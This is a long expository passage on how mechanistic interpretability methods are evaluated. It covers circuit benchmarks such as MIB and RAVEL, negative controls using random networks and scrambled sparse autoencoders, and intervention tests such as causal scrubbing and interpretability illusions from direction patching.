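
Scoring by overlap also assumes that there is one circuit to recover. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this assumption on a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They ran ACDC on five openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Three runs for each model in each of five conditions gave 75 circuits.

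The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy them by different mechanisms, because edges found only for one frequency range also helped on the others. A core of edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same range gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

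The tests might have been too weak to detect a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

Makou and colleagues did not test the indirect-object circuit, but if their result also holds there, a method could find a circuit that works as well as the published one and still score badly because it chose different edges. They suggest running a discovery method several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

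The circuit is also a poor test of a language-model agent because it is so well known that the agent may simply recall published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads and lists some of the heads "reported for GPT-2-small".

The circuit is therefore a poor answer key for individual edges. It can still serve as a rough check, since anyone defending a method that missed the name movers would need to explain why.

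### Answers from outside interpretability

Some tests on trained networks check methods against facts about the task instead of earlier interpretability research. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The models see only the moves, but the moves and the rules determine where every piece is after each turn. This gives thousands of checkable facts, such as whether there is a knight on f3.

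Karvonen and colleagues used these facts about the board to score sparse autoencoders, measuring how well the best single dictionary item predicted each fact and how much of the board they could reconstruct from all the items together. The autoencoders recovered a good deal of the board but did worse than linear probes trained directly on the board positions. The probes' success shows that the information was available in the activations in a simple form.

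The rules of Othello determine what is on the board, but not how a network represents it. Early work on an Othello model found that linear probes did badly at telling black pieces from white ones. Linear probes did very well when later researchers used them to predict whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who scored a method only on "black" and "white" would have blamed it for missing a distinction that the network encodes in other terms.

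RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2024, applies a similar idea to facts about the world. It covers entities such as cities and attributes such as country, continent and language. A method has to find the part of the model's activations that carries one attribute. For example, researchers might patch the part that supposedly encodes Tokyo's country into the model's activations on a prompt about Paris. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A method scores higher for changing the chosen attribute and for leaving the others unchanged.

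The test doesn't need an earlier circuit, because reference works can supply the facts about Paris and Tokyo. But its second half assumes that the model stores the attributes separately. A model might reasonably work out a city's language from its country. Changing the country would then change the language too, and a method that had correctly found the country would lose points.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

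MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that supplied one of the planted circuits described earlier, mostly doesn't rely on answers found by hand. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables. Both use indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues included the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively. They included the other two, which researchers had studied less, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that work well only on those tasks.

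The models are GPT-2 Small and three newer ones, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 completes 92% of the indirect-object prompts correctly but scores 10% or less on every other task, so it offers only a narrow test of methods. Final scores come from a private test set, which for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

**Finding circuits.** A method ranks the model's components or edges by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and patches everything outside each circuit with values from an altered prompt. One score measures how well the circuits perform the task, and another measures how closely they match the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. Apart from the planted circuit, the scoring uses no published list of edges, so a method isn't penalized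 for finding a different circuit that works. But the scores depend on patching, so they miss whatever patching misses.

Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching did best, along with methods that learn which edges to mask. Makou and colleagues report that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on the language models, whereas the version that integrates over activations had done better on the circuit planted in a small network.

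To test methods for finding variables, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and ask where the network stores one of its variables, such as whether an addition carries a one. The method being tested picks a location, a way to divide the activations there into features, and the feature that should represent the variable. The benchmark then swaps that feature between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

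Distributed alignment search did best. It uses labelled examples to learn directions in activation space that have the right effect when swapped. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than "neurons", Mueller and colleagues' term for the individual numbers in an activation vector. This is a serious negative result for sparse autoencoders, whose main purpose is to improve on those numbers. The comparison with distributed alignment search is less fair to sparse autoencoders, because that method's training closely resembles the test, while a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without being told which variable to look for.

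A public competition on the benchmark in 2025 produced better methods for both tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked especially well for circuits. The filtering resembles Makou and colleagues' advice to keep only the edges that recur across runs.

For variables, the largest gains came from methods that divide up activations non-linearly. These methods can find variables that no set of directions captures, but their flexibility raises the same problem as an overly powerful probe. A higher score in this track might mean that a method has found the network's own variable, or that it has become better at constructing one. Running the same method on a network that can't do the task would help distinguish these possibilities.

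## Tests on networks where there is nothing to find

A negative control tests a method on a case known to lack what the method looks for, so a sound method should find nothing. Interpretability researchers can create such a case by destroying what a network learned, for example by replacing its weights with random numbers. They repeat the whole procedure on this network, including any step where a person or a language model describes or grades the results. If the procedure still returns a finding, the same finding in the trained network is weak evidence of something the network learned.

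Researchers can also randomise the labels or part of the interpretability tool. Random labels leave the network intact but break the link between its activations and the property a probe is supposed to predict. Scrambling a sparse autoencoder's dictionary leaves the network and the data unchanged but destroys part of what the autoencoder learned. Each control only tests claims about what it removed, so one can't replace another.

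### Saliency maps

The best-known early example is a test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels most important to an image classifier's decision. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the classifier had learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

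"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and redraws the saliency maps at each stage. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains how the original network connects images to labels should look different for the new one.

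Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps did change when the labels were random, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a reader could easily have accepted them.

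Two methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, exactly or approximately, gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores was still similar. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline persists because these methods multiply by the image itself. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the network computes.

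Adebayo and colleagues also ran a classical edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge saliency methods, and that a method whose output doesn't depend on the weights can't help anyone debug them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images. An ordinary photograph often has one prominent object, so a trained network and a random one might both produce maps that show the object's outline. Yona and Greenfeld built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient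 both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

Binder and colleagues raised two further problems in 2023. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and the most active channels in those layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a perfect map should change only partly. A map of pure noise also does very well on the test, because it looks different every time. A method that passes a negative control might be sensitive to the network or useless, and researchers need a positive control to tell which.

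### Control tasks for probes

A probe trained on labelled examples might learn the task itself instead of revealing something in the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

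Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on random tags would have a selectivity of only 5 percentage points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech would be weak evidence about the network, because a probe with that much capacity could have memorised the answers, though low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

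"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes that researchers commonly used were not selective, while linear probes were far more selective and almost as accurate. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were substantially more selective on the second. Someone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

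Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by itself. They use the trained network, so they can't show whether training produced the information a probe finds. Testing that requires a network with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders produce too many dictionary items for people to inspect, so researchers usually have language models inspect them. One model reads passages where an item is active and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict where else the item will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the item's interpretability score.

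Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on training. They used models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
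- a model with random weights apart from its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred

The researchers scored 100 random latents from each autoencoder. A language model saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the latent's description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings scored near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest model did relatively badly, so the scores were more informative for that model. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer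 from a random one.

A simple measure did reveal a difference in the larger models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most items continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. An item that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score, even though an untrained network can have such an item.

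A random network may contain interpretable items because the text it processes already has structure. Suppose the activations x at the input are a mix of a few directions out of a large set, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged, so each input is still a mix of only a few directions. A transformer also contains non-linear steps, but in small simulations random networks preserved this kind of structure and may have strengthened it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

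The papers reporting these tests don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess models, autoencoders recovered much more of the board from trained networks than from random ones. Recovering the board is a much harder test than producing features that are easy to describe.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network

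A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder determines which items are active on an input and how strongly. The decoder stores a direction for each item and adds the active ones together to rebuild the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and prevented either the encoder or the decoder from learning properly.

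The first of three restrictions fixed the decoder's directions at random values. The second let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder's directions at random, so that the autoencoder could learn only the decoder and the thresholds at which items became active.

The table shows their results for one popular design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The probing scores are the accuracy of classifiers that see only the one or five most relevant items; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing is the score on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others.

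| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one item | Probing, five items | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of items scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

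Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use whichever restricted baseline scored best on each measure, and no single baseline in the table comes close to the fully trained autoencoder on all of them. Across two designs and three combinations of model and layer, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one item, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons may have been too small to detect a difference.

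The restricted autoencoders are also less random than their names suggest. The random directions in the second row were drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, and the encoder was still trained to use them. In the third row, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 allows substantial learning.

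However, tightening the restriction to 0.95, which lowers that limit to about 0.31, reduced the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-item probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This supports the weaker conclusion that an autoencoder can score fairly well on these tests with much of its dictionary left close to random. The scores alone therefore don't show that it has found the model's features.

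### Scrambling a finished dictionary

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. As one check, he took a trained autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and shuffled its decoder directions. Each feature was still active on the same inputs but was now paired with another feature's direction, which made the autoencoder useless for reconstructing activations or changing the model's behaviour. He also made a version with random weights and about the same number of active features per input.

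| SAEBench test | Original | Scrambled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five items) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

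The first three tests did not detect the damage at all. They measure only when items are active, which depends on the encoder, so scrambling the decoder can't affect their scores. That is fine for checking whether an item is a good detector of French text, but it is a problem for anyone who takes a high score as evidence that the item's direction represents French inside the model.

The other three tests change items and measure the consequences, so they depend on the decoder. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to confuse, say, profession with gender, and checks whether removing the items linked to gender corrects the probe. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the items for one profession damages the probe for that profession more than the probes for other professions. Both scores fell to about zero. For targeted probe perturbation, the drop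 is weak evidence because the original score was tiny and varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.029).

These two tests detected a scrambled decoder, but Chanin's other checks showed that they were unreliable. When the tests removed 500 items at a time, both scores fell as autoencoders were trained more. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features and made a perfect autoencoder for them by hand. At its usual setting, spurious correlation removal ranked this autoencoder below 11 of the 35 he had trained.

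The artificial data provided another negative control. The autoencoders had room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 features, so their scores on tasks about the remaining features should not have correlated with their quality. But for targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was stronger on those tasks than on tasks about features the autoencoders could represent. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. He found sparse probing with the larger set of tasks the most reliable, although it was one of the three tests that failed to detect the scrambled decoder.

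The random autoencoder scored about 0.74 on both probing tests, where guessing gives 0.5. Without this baseline, a researcher might take a score of 0.74 as a sign that a trained autoencoder had found something.

### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. Some spots in its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons. If someone tests a thousand unrelated spots, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about fifty will look significant.

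The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Its activations at each layer are then reduced to their main directions of variation, and each direction is tested for a correlation with whether the review was positive or negative. Many of the correlations are significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon, but the probe's success is a real effect and needs another explanation.

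The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed or the sample, or comes from testing many things without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, for example because the researcher considered only linear features and the network uses something else.
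- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher measures whether a probe can read sentiment from a layer, and reports that the layer computes sentiment.

The random BERT shows the first and the last of these. Better statistics help with estimation error, and comparing with random networks helps with mismatched claims. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four, and a random baseline does not remove it.

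The proposed remedy is to test every finding against a computational null, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. A researcher applies the same method to B such networks. If k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test limits false alarms to the chosen rate, so at the 5% level, up to one random network in twenty would still pass as meaningful.

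Sentiment probes on trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised networks. Part-of-speech probes were significantly more accurate than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

A third experiment used the activations that place names produced in a small Pythia model to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% when the embeddings passed through random layers, and rose slightly above 45% when they passed through the trained layers. So the model does learn something about geography in its later layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

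The right null depends on the claim being tested. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, while randomising all but the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers add. Rotating the activations mixes the neurons together but keeps all the information. This makes it a suitable null for the claim that individual neurons are special, but not for a linear probe, which would do just as well after the rotation.

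The paper argues that such tests take little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5% significance level and many methods need no new training. Sparse autoencoders are an exception because they do need training. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of theirs, so training one for each of 20 random networks would take about 240 hours.

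### What a failed control shows

The probe could read sentiment from random BERT because a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and "terrible" gets the same list every time it appears. Later layers mix these lists but rarely destroy them, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which patterns come from negative words. The result shows that the activations encode sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment, let alone that it used the information.

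The noisy-embedding control by Heap and colleagues fits this account. When a word had a different embedding each time it appeared, interpretability scores fell almost to chance, even though the rest of the network was fully trained.

A failed control therefore undermines a particular inference, but the conclusion may still be true. BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that a random network lacks, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show it. The paper on dead salmons makes the same point about parts of speech. The layers that failed the test do contain the information, much of which was already in the embeddings. The relevant result is how much better the trained network does than the random one.

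It also matters whether a random network yields the same explanation as the trained one or only the same score. Guided backpropagation drew nearly the same map for both networks, so the map can't show what the trained network had learned. The autoencoders in the Pythia study found different features in trained and random models, but those features received similar scores. That result casts doubt on the scoring method and leaves largely open whether the autoencoders themselves are reliable. Methods based on interventions face both problems too, since Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, can also yield explanations of random networks.

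The invented researcher whose probe identified harmful requests with 95% accuracy could train the same kind of probe on copies of the model with random weights. If those probes reached 93%, her result would mostly reflect the words in the requests. If they reached only 60%, she could say that training had made harmfulness, or something correlated with it in her data, much easier to read from the layer she probed. In either case, she still wouldn't know whether the model uses that information.

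## Tests that intervene on the network

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe has found, a researcher has to change that information and see what the model does. Many researchers treat this as the decisive kind of test, because an interpretation such as "this head copies names" is a causal claim that predicts what will happen if someone alters the head. Such experiments are also unusually easy to run on networks, because a researcher can rerun the same input and change only one activation.

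An intervention can still mislead, because it may push the network into behaving in ways it normally doesn't, and because several incompatible interpretations may predict the same result.

### Three tests of one small network

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, explains its method with a network that receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is above 3. According to the proposed interpretation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines their results into the answer. Component C also feeds into D, but under this interpretation neither C nor the third number matters.

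The simplest test is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on (5, 0, 7), for which the answer is yes, and saves A's activation. She then runs it on (1, 2, 4), for which the answer is no, but replaces A's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes to yes, A carries something that affects the answer. She still doesn't know what A checks, because the result would be the same if A checked whether the first number is above 4 or whether it is larger than the second.

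An interchange intervention tests what the component represents. The researcher makes the same swap in the network and in the proposed algorithm, then compares their answers. Suppose she patches A from (4, 9, 2) into the run on (1, 2, 4). If A checks whether the first number is above 3, the answer should change to yes. If either of the other two descriptions is correct, the answer should stay no. She also tries swaps that should make no difference, such as patching A from (5, 0, 7) into (1, 6, 2), where the second number already makes the answer yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, with 1 as a perfect score.

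Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory behind these tests in *Causal Abstraction*. Under this theory, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if the two respond to matching interventions in matching ways. To test this, the researcher has to know which activations to swap. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tests the wrong locations may miss a structure that is there. Distributed alignment search, familiar from the MIB benchmark, learns the location. Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* presents the method as a way to find out whether the network represents a variable and, if so, how to patch it.

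Causal scrubbing tests every part of an interpretation at once by making all the replacements that should be harmless if the interpretation is right. Suppose the starting input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes. Only D's result should matter for the answer, so the procedure picks another input with the answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4), and uses it in place of the original at D. It then picks separate inputs for the components that feed into D.

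| Component | What its input must share with (8, 0, 4) | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | The first number is above 3 | (6, 2, 9) |
| B | The second number is not above 3 | (7, 1, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (2, 9, 0) |

The procedure then goes back one more step. A should depend only on the first number, so it receives the 6 from its own input and the second and third numbers from another random input. B receives the 1 and two random numbers. D therefore combines activations from several unrelated inputs, and the answer should still be yes.

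Redwood Research repeats this with many random draws and compares the average loss, a measure of the network's errors, with that of the untouched network:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100% means the replacements left the average loss unchanged.

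Saying that a component C doesn't matter means that it carries no information relevant to the task. The network may still fail if C is set to zero, because later components may rely on C's activations staying within their usual range. Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces C's activation with its activation on another real input chosen at random, because this removes the information and keeps the range. Replacing it with zero or an average can put the network in states it wasn't trained in, with unpredictable effects on its score.

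### What causal scrubbing found

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The researchers proposed an interpretation of what three attention heads check. It recovered 88% of the performance when they also specified how two of the heads get their information, 84% when they specified this only for the third head, and 72% when they specified it for all three. A more detailed interpretation permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

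The second case was induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the usual account, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a second head uses this to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. This account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction tends to help, so it was incomplete. The test helped the researchers find some of what was missing, and they raised the figure to 86% by letting the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding other routes for information.

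Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, so it would accept either description of the translation neuron that might detect doctors or men. An interpretation can also score better by leaving something out. Suppose a network follows a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those components only do harm, so an interpretation that omits them scores better because causal scrubbing then scrambles them. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the interpretation, choosing those that would change the score most.

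Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, later wrote that the results had led them to give up interpretability research within months, and that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. In a comment written a few months after the research, the team also expressed regret at having been too sure of how to interpret the scores. Someone replying to Shlegeris pointed out that published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test. A demanding test that some explanations pass and others fail is at least informative, even if nobody knows exactly how to interpret a score of 72%.

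### Components that compensate

An intervention can miss a component that matters, as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit showed. McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation in large language models in 2023. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises the finding that patching a whole component can give a false negative because later components that are normally inactive become active once it is disturbed.

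If removing a component has no effect, the network can work without it, which may be all that someone who wants to prune the network needs to know. But the component may still have contributed in the normal run, with other components taking over once it was removed. A researcher who wants to know how the network normally produces its answer therefore has to look for these backups too, for example by removing several components together.

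### Directions that work only when patched

Makelov and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite error, where patching has the predicted effect but the network doesn't normally use what was patched. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component, as they must if features are directions. Let h be the activation vector in the base run, h′ the vector in the source run, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

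h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

which replaces the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone.

Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network that returns its input. Given a number x, it computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and they call such a direction dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

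With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Patching the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching the first or second entry alone doesn't change the output. But patching along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that mixes these two entries equally, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first entry supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output. The effect on the output therefore can't distinguish v from the third entry, which the network actually uses.

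Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The indirect-object circuit uses a signal for whether the name to avoid came first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this signal, both in the layer-8 perceptron, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after layer 8, through which the signal has to pass. A successful patch reverses the signal and pushes the model towards the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

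| Patch | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole perceptron | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

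The perceptron computes 3,072 internal activations and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations can't affect the rest of the model. If the direction carried the signal, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions wouldn't matter, but doing so removed most of the effect. Patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The direction that distributed alignment search found in the residual stream passed both checks, so it was faithful, unlike the misleading one the method found in the perceptron.

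In the larger GPT-2 XL, the researchers found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They also showed that patching a direction is nearly equivalent to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but not that the layer stored the fact.

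Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet the definition, so the proposed check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

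In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues partly concede the first objection. The toy network's hidden layer can be described just as accurately in rotated coordinates, with the suspicious direction taking the role of the third entry. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as attention heads and perceptrons, which seem to do different jobs. They also consider whether the perceptron does carry the signal, in two directions whose effects cancel out. They think this is unlikely because their argument implies that every perceptron between two communicating components would have such a pair, and because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers.

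I think the result with random weights is the strongest evidence in the dispute. If a direction works equally well in a layer that has learned nothing, its success can't show what the layer learned. Simple overfitting, the second objection, is an unlikely explanation because Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They did find overfitting when they trained on only a few names.

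Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction an illusion, since a good direction can be split up in the same way. Geiger co-wrote the reply and also became a co-author of the original paper's 2024 published version, so the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Despite the dispute, it is good practice to patch the residual stream where possible, since everything at that token has to pass through it, and to check more than the change in the output.

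### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Patching also lies behind the faithfulness scores that researchers use to compare circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ask whether such a score picks the better of two circuits. Their main score is

F(S) = −average over prompts x of KL( p_M(· | x) ‖ p_S(· | x) )

Here p_M is the full model's probability distribution over possible answers, and p_S is the distribution after replacing the signals on every connection outside circuit S with other values. A perfect circuit scores 0, and all others score below 0.

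The replacements also change the inputs to the components inside the circuit, which then compute under conditions that never occur in the full model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They suspect that a circuit may score well because it is robust to those conditions, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

To test this, they needed a separate measure of behaviour, Q. For most tasks, Q is the share of answers on new prompts for which the circuit's top answer matches the full model's, including its mistakes. For GPT-2's year task, it is the share of completions that give a later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if B behaves better than W but gets the lower score:

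Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

They compared only circuits of equal size, since a smaller circuit could do worse simply because it contains less of the network.

In their first experiment, they started with published circuits for four tasks in language models and the planted circuits in ten InterpBench networks, so they used no discovery method. They then replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with components from outside it. The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits that the score misranked with each kind of replacement value.

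| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year (Greater-Than) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros as the replacement values, the score did worse than chance on the year task. The circuits it wrongly favoured had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. It also ranked altered circuits above the published one in 55.6% of comparisons, compared with 1.7% when the replacement values came from other prompts.

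The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods, each run 30 times per task. The results below are for the language-model tasks. The average loss is how much lower Q was for the higher-scoring circuit, averaged over misranked pairs.

| Discovery method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss (points) | Misranked, zeros | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
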